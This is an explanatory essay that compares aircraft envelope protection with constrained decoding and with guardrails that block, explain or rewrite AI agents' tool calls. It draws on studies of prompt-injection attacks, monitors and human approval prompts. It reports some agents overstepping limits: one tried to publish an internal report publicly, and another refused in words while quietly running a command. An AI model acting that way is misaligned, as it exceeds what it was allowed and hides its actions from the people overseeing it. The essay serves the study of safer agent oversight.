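The crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 shows how dangerous an override can be. On the night of 12 February 2009, the plane, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot. It had a stick shaker and a *stick pusher*, which moves the control column forward to lower the nose when the wing stalls. A pilot can overpower the pusher by pulling with 80 pounds of force.

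The crew had set a switch for icing, which made the stall warning come on at a speed 15 knots higher than usual, but had chosen a landing speed for a wing without ice. As the aircraft slowed, its airspeed display showed the approaching limit for 18 seconds, and neither pilot reacted. At 131 knots the stall warning shook the control column and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still 20 knots above its stalling speed, according to the FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, an account of lessons from the accident.

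The captain added some power but pulled back with a force of 37 pounds. According to the NTSB's reconstruction, the pull raised the load to about 1.4 g while the speed fell to 125 knots. Stalling speed rises with the square root of load, so at 1.4 g it was about 131 knots, and the wing stalled. The pusher activated three times, and the captain pulled with 41 pounds after the first activation, 90 after the second and 160 after the third. The aircraft hit a house 27 seconds after the first warning, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

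The NTSB concluded that the captain had not recognised the pusher's action as a proper step in stall recovery, and overriding it made things worse. If he had let the pusher lower the nose and then responded correctly, the aircraft might have recovered in time. That is not certain, because the first officer had also raised the flaps, which increased the stalling speed.

Boeing's soft limits use force to distinguish a deliberate override from an accidental one. The Colgan captain pulled with twice the force needed to overpower the pusher, yet the NTSB attributes his response to startle and confusion. A frightened pilot may pull harder without deciding to override anything, but is less likely to press a separate button by mistake, which is a reason to prefer the button to a limit that pilots can override by force. A hard limit on angle of attack, with working sensors, would probably have prevented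 the stall however hard the captain pulled.

Better training can reduce the harm from an override, and the captain's training had prepared him poorly. At the time, the FAA's test standards required pilots to respond to an approaching stall by adding full power and losing as little altitude as possible. Airlines did not have to show their pilots a stick pusher in action. The FAA has since made reducing the angle of attack the first step. The NTSB also pointed to other accidents in which pilots had responded wrongly to a pusher.

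### Air France 447: when the protection drops out

A hard limit can also switch off when the crew needs it. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an A330, was cruising over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The flight controls reacted as designed, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. They rejected the false speeds, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and changed to a control law with fewer protections. The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It fell into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

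In normal law, the A330 would not have stalled even with full back stick, but in alternate law a sustained pull stalled it. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, and the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

The automatic trim made recovery harder. Niedermeier and Lambregts explain that it kept adjusting the tailplane to match the co-pilot's pull until the tailplane reached its nose-up stop. After that, a brief push on the stick was not enough to lower the nose. A 777 stops trimming automatically when it enters one of its backup modes, so its pilots would have had to trim the nose up themselves.

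The cockpit displays showed the change of control law, and the other co-pilot mentioned alternate law aloud. Niedermeier and Lambregts still judge that the crew was not fully aware of what the change had removed. An operator under stress can read that a protection has been lost without remembering which actions have become dangerous.

They also describe a crew that didn't notice a protection coming on. In 2000, turbulence over the North Atlantic triggered the stall protection of an A340. Neither pilot touched the stick for 18 seconds, and the aircraft climbed 2,400 feet, through the altitude of a nearby A330. A slight push on the stick would have restored ordinary control, but the crew got no sound or text message indicating that the protection was on.

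Keeping Airbus's envelope protection on when sensors fail can be dangerous. Near Pamplona in 2014, the computers kept it on despite false sensor readings, and it pushed the nose down. Designers of soft limits must also decide whether to keep protection on when sensors fail, and the Boeing 777 drops its own when it loses its air data. But losing protection may matter more to pilots who have learned to rely on a limit they can't exceed.

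Airbus has since tried to make the loss of protections less frequent and less complete. It wrote in 2023 that upgrades since 2020 let the autopilot on the A320 and A330 continue through more sensor failures, and keep more alerts and protections available in alternate law. Since 2021, Airbus has also offered its aircraft with a backup that calculates airspeed from angle of attack, weight and load. This would have helped with the blocked pitot tubes on Flight 447, but not with frozen angle-of-attack sensors like those near Pamplona.

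### What the two sides assume

Rogers starts with US regulations, which make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. He argues that pilots can't exercise this authority if software stops them from using the aircraft's full capability. A rule about who answers for a flight doesn't show that passengers are safer when that person can override every limit, though it would be unfair to blame a pilot for a crash that the software prevented the pilot from avoiding. Lauber compares hard limits to anti-skid brakes, which stop an aircraft better than a pilot's feet can. Rogers replies that a pilot can turn anti-skid off.

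Neither side claims that designers can foresee everything. Rogers cites the F-16 fighter, whose designers did not predict a type of deep stall. Its hard limits prevented pilots from making the control movements they needed to recover, leaving ejection as the last option, and the manufacturer later added a manual override. In Warsaw in 1993, an A320 landed on a wet runway and skimmed over the water. With too little weight on the wheels, the computers did not detect the landing and kept the reverse thrust locked, and the aircraft could not stop on the remaining runway. Lauber conceded that Airbus's designers had probably missed some circumstances too, but he thought preventing the common kinds of fatal accident mattered more.

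The accident record gives that view some support. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, which killed 848 people. None involved aircraft with computerised controls. Two such aircraft stalled and crashed soon afterwards, Flight 447 and the A320 near Perpignan, both after sensor failures had disabled the protection. Designers also make mistakes. In 2008, false angle-of-attack data made an A330 pitch down violently near Learmonth in Australia, but this was the only known case of that design flaw affecting the flight path in 28 million flight hours. These figures suggest that pilots make mistakes more often than designers do, but, like Airbus's accident rates, they don't separate hard limits from soft ones.

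The two sides also disagree about whether the computers or the pilot has better information. The computers measure angle of attack and load continuously, while the pilot of an A330 has no direct display of angle of attack. This makes the computers better at holding an aircraft just short of a stall. But the pilot can see a mountain or a runway and notice when a reading makes no sense, so the pilot can better judge when hitting the ground is a greater danger than bending the wings.

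Whether to allow an override depends on how often pilots would use it wrongly. Suppose pilots ask for more than the limit allows 1,000 times, and the limit is right 990 times. With an override, they might save the aircraft in 8 of the other 10 cases. But if they also overrode a correct limit 2 percent of the time, they would endanger about 20 aircraft, and the override would do more harm than good. If a separate button reduced that rate to half a percent, they would endanger about 5, and the override would be worth having.

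## Language models forced into a valid format

Software can limit each piece of text a language model writes, much as an aircraft's computers continuously limit a pilot's commands. Programs that use a model's output usually need it in an exact format. For example, a calendar program may accept only JSON, a text format with named fields, and one missing bracket makes the request unreadable. Developers can ask for the format in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. *Constrained decoding* prevents the model from breaking the format, but it can also turn an obvious error into a wrong answer that looks fine.

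### Removing tokens and rescaling the rest

A language model writes one *token* at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model calculates new probabilities from the longer text.

Constrained decoding adds a step before the pick. As *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes it, the software sets the probability of a token to zero if the token cannot lead to a complete output in the format. It then rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

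new probability of a permitted token = old probability / *m*

Here *m* is the *feasible mass*, the total probability the model had placed on permitted tokens. If a model gives an opening bracket a probability of 0.02 and the format forbids everything else, *m* is 0.02 and the bracket's probability rises to 1.

This is the masking described at the start for actions A, B and C. Unlike projection, it changes the whole distribution before a token is picked, so the override rate is always zero. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) show in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that the two are still related, because of all the distributions over permitted tokens, the rescaled one is closest to the model's own by a standard measure. The distance between them is log(1/*m*).

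The program receives only permitted output, as it would with projection. The model also gets no indication of which tokens the format forced, because it calculates its next probabilities from the text so far, which doesn't mark them.

### How valid steps lead to an improbable answer

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test in which a model must write five random bits, and the format permits only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of about 3 percent without masking. With masking, the model still starts with 0 half the time, because both first bits are permitted. After a first 0, only 0 is permitted at each step, so masking raises the probability of 00000 from about 3 percent to 50 percent.

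The alternative is to sample from the model's distribution restricted to valid texts. The simplest way is to let the model write whole strings without a mask and discard the invalid ones. Each of the 17 valid strings then comes up about 6 percent of the time. Discarding divides the probability of every valid text by the same number, here 17/32, whereas masking divides it by the product of the feasible masses along that text's path. That product is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for the strings that start with 1.

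Masking fails here because it doesn't account for how likely each permitted token is to lead to a valid ending. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that multiplying each token's probability by that chance before rescaling gives the restricted distribution exactly. In the example, a 0 leads to a valid ending with probability 1/16 and a 1 always does, so 0 gets a probability of 1/17. Masking is exact only when the chance of a valid ending is the same for every permitted token.

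Nie and colleagues measured the gap between the two distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The gap is 0.44 in the five-bit example. With the model Qwen3-8B, it was between 0.17 and 0.68 for JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts, and reached 0.996 for nested brackets. Discarding invalid texts is impractical for nested brackets, because the model writes a valid one only about once in ten million attempts.

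Li and colleagues also give an example from programming. A user of version 2.0 of the software library PyTorch wants the rank of a matrix. The model assigns a probability of 57.44 percent to *matrix_rank*, which no longer works in that version, 19.21 percent to its replacement, *linalg.matrix_rank*, and 0.20 percent to *matrix_power*, which calculates something else. The mask can't forbid the opening token "matrix", because some working functions start with it. After "matrix_", the model places 99.59 percent on "rank", which the mask forbids, leaving a feasible mass of 0.41 percent. Masking therefore multiplies the probability of every remaining token by about 240, and the final probability of *matrix_power* is 57.70 percent.

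The mask raised the correct function's probability slightly, to 20.12 percent. But it also changed the most likely result from a call that would fail when the program ran to a call to a real function that does the wrong job.

### Wrong answers in valid format

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, counted such cases in three small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Ray compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing it by constrained decoding. The table gives the results as percentages of all outputs.

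| Outcome | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5 | 88.9 |
| Invalid | 38.5 | 0.0 |

Enforcing the format removed every invalid output but did not increase the number of usable answers. Almost all of these visible failures became wrong answers in a valid format. Some of the invalid outputs had contained the right answer, which a person could have recovered. If those count as correct, enforcement lowered average accuracy from 19.7 to 11.0 percent. However, it made SmolLM2, which was poor at following the format on its own, more accurate.

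In a second test, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry had a valid format with or without enforcement, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5 percent without enforcement to 48.0 percent with it. Of the 104 wrong entries under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. For example, the model turned a request for a 30-minute meeting into a 180-minute entry, which a calendar program would accept.

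### Whether the mask lowers accuracy

Reddy and colleagues attribute large losses in accuracy to the mask. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a 14-billion-parameter model answered 76.0 percent correctly with an ordinary prompt and 70.8 percent when the prompt also described a JSON format. With the mask added, it answered 47.6 percent correctly. Five smaller models showed the same pattern, with the mask lowering their accuracy by about 9 to 28 percentage points.

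Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Constrained Decoding*. They tested models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters on mathematics and on a puzzle that asks for the last letter of each of several names. With the same prompt and required format, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. For instance, when Llama3-8B reasoned freely and then wrote its answer in JSON, constrained decoding raised its score on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 74.7 to 77.8 percent.

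They also proved that the mask can't lower the correct answer's probability if it permits that answer and if the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. Masking divides the answer's probability by feasible masses, which are never above 1. This is why the correct PyTorch function became slightly more likely.

Much of the disagreement comes from scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure. In the comparison above, Reddy and colleagues counted it as a success, so the unmasked model could ignore the format without losing marks. On their stricter scores, which also require a valid format, masking came within half a point of prompting alone, or beat it, for all six models on MATH500. The right score depends on the use, because a program may not be able to read a badly formatted answer that a person could.

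The proof also gives reason to doubt that the mask caused Ray's calendar result. Every entry generated without the mask was already valid, so a mask that permitted all valid entries could not have made the correct ones less likely. The software may have enforced a stricter format than the one stated, for example by fixing the field order or spacing, or the two runs may have differed in some other way. Ray treats the serving software as part of what the test measures, and found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed with the software.

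In practice, masks sometimes forbid correct answers. Li and colleagues used a mask that checks whether a program is well typed. On a set of basic programming problems, it lowered StarCoder2's score from 56.67 to 52.05 percent, a drop they attribute to limitations of the checker. Nguyen and colleagues forbade correct answers deliberately. They asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but permitted only other words, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.6 to 83.4 percent.

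### Room to reason and the size of the model

The condition about reasoning matters because a model works out a hard problem in the text it writes. If the format covers that text, the mask can change the reasoning as well as the answer, and the proof no longer applies. Nguyen and colleagues say the mask can then help or hurt performance. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a hard mathematics competition by 6.6 points.

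Language models can score much lower when they have to reason inside JSON than when they reason first. On the last-letter puzzle, Llama3-8B scored 2.0 percent when it had to reason inside an enforced JSON field and 71.0 percent when it reasoned freely before an enforced answer. The effect varies by model, and Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher with its reasoning inside the field.

A format can also leave a model no room to reason. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini hard mathematics problems and forced it to answer through a function call. The model wrote only the call's arguments, and its accuracy fell from 60 to 10 percent.

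Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that merely asking for a format lowered the accuracy of six openly available models by 3.9 points on average, and that the mask lowered it by another 1.6. They gave credit for correct answers in invalid output, as Reddy and colleagues did in their first comparison, so scoring doesn't explain why they found the mask so much less harmful than Reddy and colleagues did. Perhaps the models in Reddy and colleagues' tests did more of their reasoning outside the JSON when no mask prevented it.

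Stronger models lose less accuracy when the task is well within their ability. Fan mostly requested JSON without enforcing it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent on hard mathematics with or without the request. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3 to 34.3 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 percent, largely because its longer answers hit a length limit, but Lee and colleagues found no average loss for the same model. On harder competition problems, even Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent.

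Together, the studies support using a mask on the final answer when a program requires a particular format, as long as the mask permits every correct answer and the model can reason freely first. They give much less support for enforcing a format from the first token, especially when the model is small and the problem is hard.

### What the overseer loses

An invalid output is a useful warning that the model may have misunderstood the request or had an answer that did not fit the format. The receiving program can then try again or ask a person. Constrained decoding forces every output to be valid, so the 100 percent validity rate, like the zero violations of a policy trained behind a filter, carries no information about the model.

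The mask can hide a contradiction. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a model correctly listed the last letters of four names as o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". When the mask required exactly four letters, the output was "oyaa". Rules like this, which use knowledge about the answer, produced most of the gains in their last-letter tests. The correction was right, but it removed a sign that the model was unreliable at copying its own result. If the model had listed the wrong letters, the mask would have produced a wrong answer with the required four letters.

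Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that constrained decoding corrected some errors but made other outputs valid without completing the task. Two models had written prices as text when the format required numbers, and constrained decoding fixed this completely. But on a task that required a web search and an email, Qwen3-0.6B called only the search, and its output passed because the format required at least one call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls and earned full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

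Checking an output's content catches errors that a format check misses. Ray recommends that developers track the share of outputs that are correctly formatted but wrong, and test simply asking for JSON before enforcing it. Measuring that share requires known answers or a separate check, and a live system often has neither.

### Drafting first, backtracking and logging feasible mass

The simplest remedy is to let the model write a free draft, then have it or a second model copy the result into the format under a mask. With the draft in context, the format's tokens become more probable, so the mask changes less. Reddy and colleagues found that this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's strict score on GSM8K from 15.2 to 39.0 percent, and a 14-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 from 47.6 to 58.6 percent. In their tests, the extra step increased a 7-billion-parameter model's total time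 on all 500 problems from 1.57 to 1.78 minutes.

Copying sometimes fails. On MATH500, 73 to 84 percent of correct drafts led to a correct final answer, and wrong drafts almost never did. But unlike masking alone, drafting gives an overseer a proposed answer to compare with the final one. A program that stores both can flag the cases where they differ.

Backtracking lets a model abandon a bad start. When Li and colleagues' method finds that "rank" is forbidden after "matrix_", it recalculates the probability of starting with "matrix", which drops from 60.46 to 0.55 percent. It then keeps that start about 1 time in 110 and otherwise goes back and picks another. Li and colleagues proved that this preserves the model's relative probabilities for the valid texts the search has explored.

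One test of backtracking used functions that had moved to longer names in a new version of the TensorFlow library. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B chose the right function 7.2 percent of the time without a mask, 18.4 percent with one and 54.9 percent with backtracking. On code from real projects, the corresponding scores were 21.7, 35.6 and 49.3 percent. The gains on general programming problems were only a few points. Backtracking takes extra computation, and it can't take back text that a user has already read or a program has acted on.

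Logging feasible mass restores some of the lost warning without changing the output. The software already calculates it, since it divides by feasible mass at every step. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, feasible mass had a correlation of 0.71 with correct final answers across drafts. But it still measures how much the mask changed, not whether the answer is right. When Reddy and colleagues used it to choose among five drafts, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 47.0 percent, compared with 50.0 percent for a majority vote.

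An average over the whole text can hide the step that matters. If 99 tokens have a feasible mass of 1 and one has 0.0041, as in the PyTorch example, the average is 0.99, so a log should record the lowest value and where it occurred. A low value at an opening bracket may only mean that the model would have started with a sentence, but a low value inside a function name or an amount suggests that the mask changed the answer. The log would probably not flag the 180-minute meeting, because the format allowed any positive whole number as a duration.

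## Agents whose tool calls are blocked, rewritten or explained

Constrained decoding limits the text a language model writes. An *agent* is a system in which the model also acts by calling *tools*, such as a command line, an email account or a payment service. A *guardrail* is a safety filter for these calls.

Most agents work in a loop. The model reads the user's request and the record of the run so far, then proposes a tool call. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the record. This record is usually the model's only information about what it has already done, so a false entry can mislead the model at every later step.

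Anthropic's *Hooks reference* shows where a guardrail fits into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Suppose the model proposes a command to delete a folder and its contents. Before the command runs, Claude Code passes it to a short script written by the user. The script recognises the forbidden pattern and returns a denial with the reason "Destructive command blocked by hook". Claude Code blocks the call and shows the model the reason. A script can also return a changed command, with or without a note to the model.

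### One forbidden command under four treatments

Suppose an agent is setting up a photo-sharing website, and uploads fail because the web server can't write to the photo folder. On Linux, a three-digit code sets the permissions for a folder's owner, its group and everyone else. This folder's code is 755, which lets everyone read the folder but only the owner change it. The agent proposes 777, which would let every account on the machine change the folder, but a guardrail forbids that.

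| Treatment | What the agent's record contains | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | The proposal of 777, then nothing | A person takes over |
| Block and explain | The proposal, the refusal and the reason | The agent proposes a narrower permission |
| Rewrite and report | The proposal, the executed 755 and the reason | The agent proposes a narrower permission |
| Rewrite silently | The proposal of 777, apparently executed | The agent looks for the fault elsewhere |

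The folder keeps the code 755 under all four treatments, so they differ only in what the agent knows. The Linux command for changing permissions normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so its output would not reveal a silent rewrite. When the next upload fails, the agent has good reason to rule out permissions as the cause. It may rewrite code that was working, or run the web server with administrator rights, which could be more dangerous than the command the guardrail changed. It may also finish by wrongly telling the user that the folder is open to everyone.

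The agent could discover the change by listing the folder's permissions. Even then, it might conclude that another program had reset them, and repeat the command.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a guardrail that can suggest file permissions of 755 when an agent proposes 777. This is blocking with an explanation, because the agent still decides what to do next. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists rewriting as one of six ways to intervene. The software changes the proposed action and returns it to the agent "as if it had been the original", so the agent's later reasoning starts from the changed version.

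Under Tallam's design, the agent's record would correctly list the folder's permissions as 755, but it would show 755 as the agent's own choice. An auditor who read only that record would credit the model with a safe proposal it never made. Tallam's architecture also keeps a separate, tamper-evident record of every decision, so the overseer can see a rewrite that is hidden from the agent.

Some silent rewrites are probably harmless. In Tallam's example, the software replaces a sensitive identifier with a token that stands for it, and the agent uses the token from then on. This works unless a later tool needs the identifier itself, for instance to compare its last four digits with a number on a form.

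### What "nearest" can mean for a command

File permissions have a natural measure of distance, the number of rights that change. Changing 777 to 775 removes one right, write access for users other than the owner and the group. Changing it to 755 also removes the group's write access. If the rule forbids only write access for those other users, 775 is the nearest permitted code. It would also solve the upload problem if the web server belongs to the folder's group, whereas 755 would not.

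Names, addresses and most commands have no such scale. Counting changed characters is a poor substitute, because one character can change the effect completely. The command *rm -rf build/\** deletes the visible contents of one folder. With a space before the slash, it deletes that folder and then starts deleting everything else on the machine that the user has permission to delete. Adding one letter to an email address can send a contract to a stranger.

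Very different text can also have the same effect. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, rewrote tool calls as shell commands without changing their effect. On one set of tests, this raised the rate at which four of five specialised guardrails wrongly flagged harmless actions by 21 to 47 percentage points. A guardrail that misjudges the same action in a new form may also be unreliable at judging which actions are similar.

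Two actions can serve the same immediate purpose but differ in their most important effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Either action would have put the report online, but publishing it on the public site would have leaked it. The agent itself proposed this substitute, and the guardrail blocked it and prompted the user to decide what to do.

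Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, tested a guardrail that replaces dangerous actions by household robots. In simulation, it replaced putting a phone in a microwave with putting it on a table, and throwing a basketball at a mirror with dropping the ball. These substitutes keep the object and part of the movement but give up the requested result. The guardrail did better with a real robot arm that had to move a knife along a path blocked by a cube. It had the arm move the cube away first, and the arm then completed the original task, which it could not have done with any single nearby movement.

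A designer can list the acceptable changes instead of defining a general measure of distance. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, do this for customer-service agents. Their program searches a finite list of edits for one that preserves the user's intent, as the designer has defined it, and proves that the rules permit the edited call. For example, if an account has spent 60 of its budget of 100, the program can reduce a proposed payment of 70 to 40, but only if the task allows a smaller payment.

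The program examined 1,613 denied calls, of which 252 failed because of a value such as an amount or a payment method. It found a permitted edit for 88 of them, only about 5 percent of all denials, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these edits sent a refund to the original payment method. The other denied calls needed something else, such as an earlier step or the customer's approval, or should not have been made at all. The proof shows only that the edits follow the rules. Eighteen of them charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate, which the customer may not want.

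### Whether an explanation helps

Sankar and colleagues compared denying a tool call without explanation with a denial that names the broken rule and gives a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm. They ran five models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 customer-service tasks each. With the explanation, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that the agents later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5 to 9.1 percent.

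The guardrail had little effect on task completion. Agents completed 72.7 percent of tasks without a guardrail, 68.9 percent when it denied calls without explanation and 70.9 percent when it explained its denials. The 2-point gain from explanations could be due to chance. The guardrail let through none of the calls its rules forbade, while the unguarded agents executed at least 33 such calls.

Explanations made more difference in tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts instructions into material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail model to judge whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call follows from an attack, and whether the call is safe. They used it in one system that stops the run and in another that gives the agent the guardrail's reasoning and lets it continue.

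With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks on one benchmark succeeded in 56.2 percent of runs without a guardrail and in about 1 percent with either a guardrail that stopped the run or one that gave the agent feedback. The agent completed 26.9 percent of users' tasks without a guardrail, 20.8 percent with the guardrail that stopped runs and 42.8 percent with the one that gave feedback. With a smaller agent, the completion rates were 42.6, 36.5 and 42.7 percent, so stopping runs again lowered completion, but feedback did almost no better than having no guardrail. The guardrail that stopped runs also had an extra filter on incoming text, so feedback may not explain all of the difference between the two.

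The content of the feedback also mattered. In another test by Mou and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 7.0 percent of runs when the agent received the full reasoning and in 26.0 percent when it received only a safety rating. The agent completed 58.1 percent of tasks with the full reasoning and 52.5 percent with only the rating. This makes sense for prompt injection, because an agent that learns which instruction came from an attacker can ignore it and continue with the user's task.

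### Refuse or revise

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, describe a guardrail that can let the action proceed, have the agent refuse the whole request, or ask for a revised plan that drops the harmful part. The guardrail checks each revision, up to three. Of 1,885 sampled requests for revision, 93 percent led to a final decision after one more attempt.

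They trained a guardrail model, Tri-Guard, on examples of all three decisions. The table shows results for one agent, Qwen3-32B, when attackers put instructions into tool results. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Guardrail | Attack succeeded | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Mou and colleagues' full system | 10.2 | 16.0 | 51.4 |
| Three decisions, Mou and colleagues' model | 4.2 | 0.6 | 94.6 |
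| Three decisions, untrained model | 4.8 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Three decisions, Tri-Guard | 6.1 | 61.6 | 13.9 |

The option to revise was of little use with the untrained guardrail model, which nearly always led to a refusal. Across four agents, training raised task completion from 26.5 percent with that model to 72.7 percent with Tri-Guard, but it also raised the success rate of attacks of this kind from 5.4 to 7.8 percent of runs.

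Mou and colleagues' system raised task completion in their own tests but did much worse when Sun and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark. Sun and colleagues used other agents and changed some of the benchmark's settings, so the two results may both be correct. A developer can't assume that a published completion rate will hold for a different agent.

### Two tests where revision changed little

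*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compared four conditions in 6,400 runs with four models. Agents executed unsafe calls in 10.6 percent of runs without a guardrail and 8.1 percent when a guardrail checked only the model's text. Checking the tool call itself lowered the rate to 7.7 percent, and letting the agent revise its plan lowered it to 7.1 percent. The drop from 10.6 to 7.1 percent is unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop from 7.7 to 7.1 percent easily could be.

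Agents attempted only 31 revisions in the 1,600 runs that allowed them, so revision had little chance to help. None of the 31 led to a different unsafe call, which is encouraging, but 31 cases are too few to rule out a rate of several percent. Task completion varied little across the four conditions, ranging from 70 to 71 percent according to the main text but from 34 to 38 percent according to a graph caption.

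In one run of this experiment, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to set the permissions of a Linux password file to 644, which would let every account read it. The model refused in its reply but at the same time called the tool with 640, which removes that access. Verma and colleagues judged 640 inappropriate too. The model made the substitution itself, and a user who read only the refusal would not have known that it had run any command.

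In *OSGUARD*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested agents for mistakes that no attacker had caused. They took ordinary computer tasks that an agent could already complete and changed the files or settings so that an easy shortcut would do damage. In one task, the agent had to delete a user's YouTube history without deleting the rest of the browsing history. When the guardrail blocked an action, it explained why, and the agent could try twice more.

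Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 of 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With one, it completed 28 safely, 15 ended unsafely, and the guardrail stopped the other two. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one that would have succeeded.

The guardrail probably failed mainly at recognising danger. It judged 80 percent of actions correctly in a separate test, but only half of the actions taken from the altered tasks. Feedback can't correct an action that the guardrail has let through. Together, these experiments support explaining a block rather than stopping the run when the guardrail recognises the problem and the agent has another way to finish the task. They give much less reason to expect explanations to make up for a guardrail that misses danger.

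### The missing test of silent rewriting

No published experiment appears to compare silent rewriting of tool calls with the other three treatments, or to measure how often agents notice that software has altered a call. Sankar and colleagues' automatic edits come closest, but their program searched for these edits after the runs had ended, so no agent received one.

In 22 of the 88 cases with a permitted edit, the agent later made the edited call on its own. It completed the task in 16 of those 22 cases, but in only 7 of the other 66. This suggests many of the edits were sensible. It doesn't show that delivering them would have helped, because an agent that finds the right correction is probably also handling the rest of the task better.

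A direct test would need tasks in which a later step depends on the altered value, as the photo upload does. It would have to measure how many tasks the agent completes, how many unsafe actions it takes after the rewrite, and whether its final report to the user is true. Until someone runs such a test, the case against silently rewriting tool calls relies on reasoning and on simpler examples such as the bank withdrawal. That reasoning seems strong when later steps depend on the altered value but weak otherwise.

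### Asking a person to approve

An approval prompt is the closest thing an agent has to a soft limit. The software pauses before a risky call so that a person can decide whether to allow it, but this protects the user only if the person reads the request.

Anthropic says Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, was 93 percent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most of the commands are probably safe to approve.

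In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automatic classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

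This is good evidence of habitual clicking, with two reservations. The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Its data from real use also support the finding, though less conclusively. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users may choose different modes for different kinds of work, which could explain part of the gap.

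In normal flying, a Boeing pilot rarely gets close enough to a limit to feel the controls resist, whereas a developer may see dozens of approval prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands. In the earlier calculation for aircraft, an override did more harm than good when pilots wrongly overrode 2 percent of correct limits. By comparison, the testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands.

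People look more carefully at some requests than others. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, so they are evidently reading them, though many may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. This suggests that agents should ask for approval less often and for larger decisions.

Auto mode similarly blocks risky calls and lets the model look for another way, then returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A guardrail described in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) first gives the agent corrective feedback. Only if the agent uses up its retries does the guardrail block the call and send a person the full history. In auto mode, the classifier should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside party. A user who wants to do this must leave the mode or run the command personally. As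 with the separate override button proposed for airliners, nobody can do it by clicking "approve" out of habit.

Approval also loses its meaning if software rewrites the call afterwards. For example, a customer who approved a refund to one card has not approved a refund to another. Sankar and colleagues therefore tie each confirmation to the exact action, its inputs and the details shown to the customer, and let the agent use it only once. Any change requires a new confirmation.

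### What a record of an intervention should contain

A useful record contains the proposed action, the rule it broke, the executed action and who was told. For the silently rewritten command, it would show that the agent requested 777 permissions, that the rule bans write access for everyone but the owner, that the system set 755 instead, and that the agent was not told. An overseer could then calculate how often actions were overridden and find later steps that relied on the agent's false entry. The agent's own record is not a substitute, because after a silent rewrite it is wrong about either what happened or who chose it.

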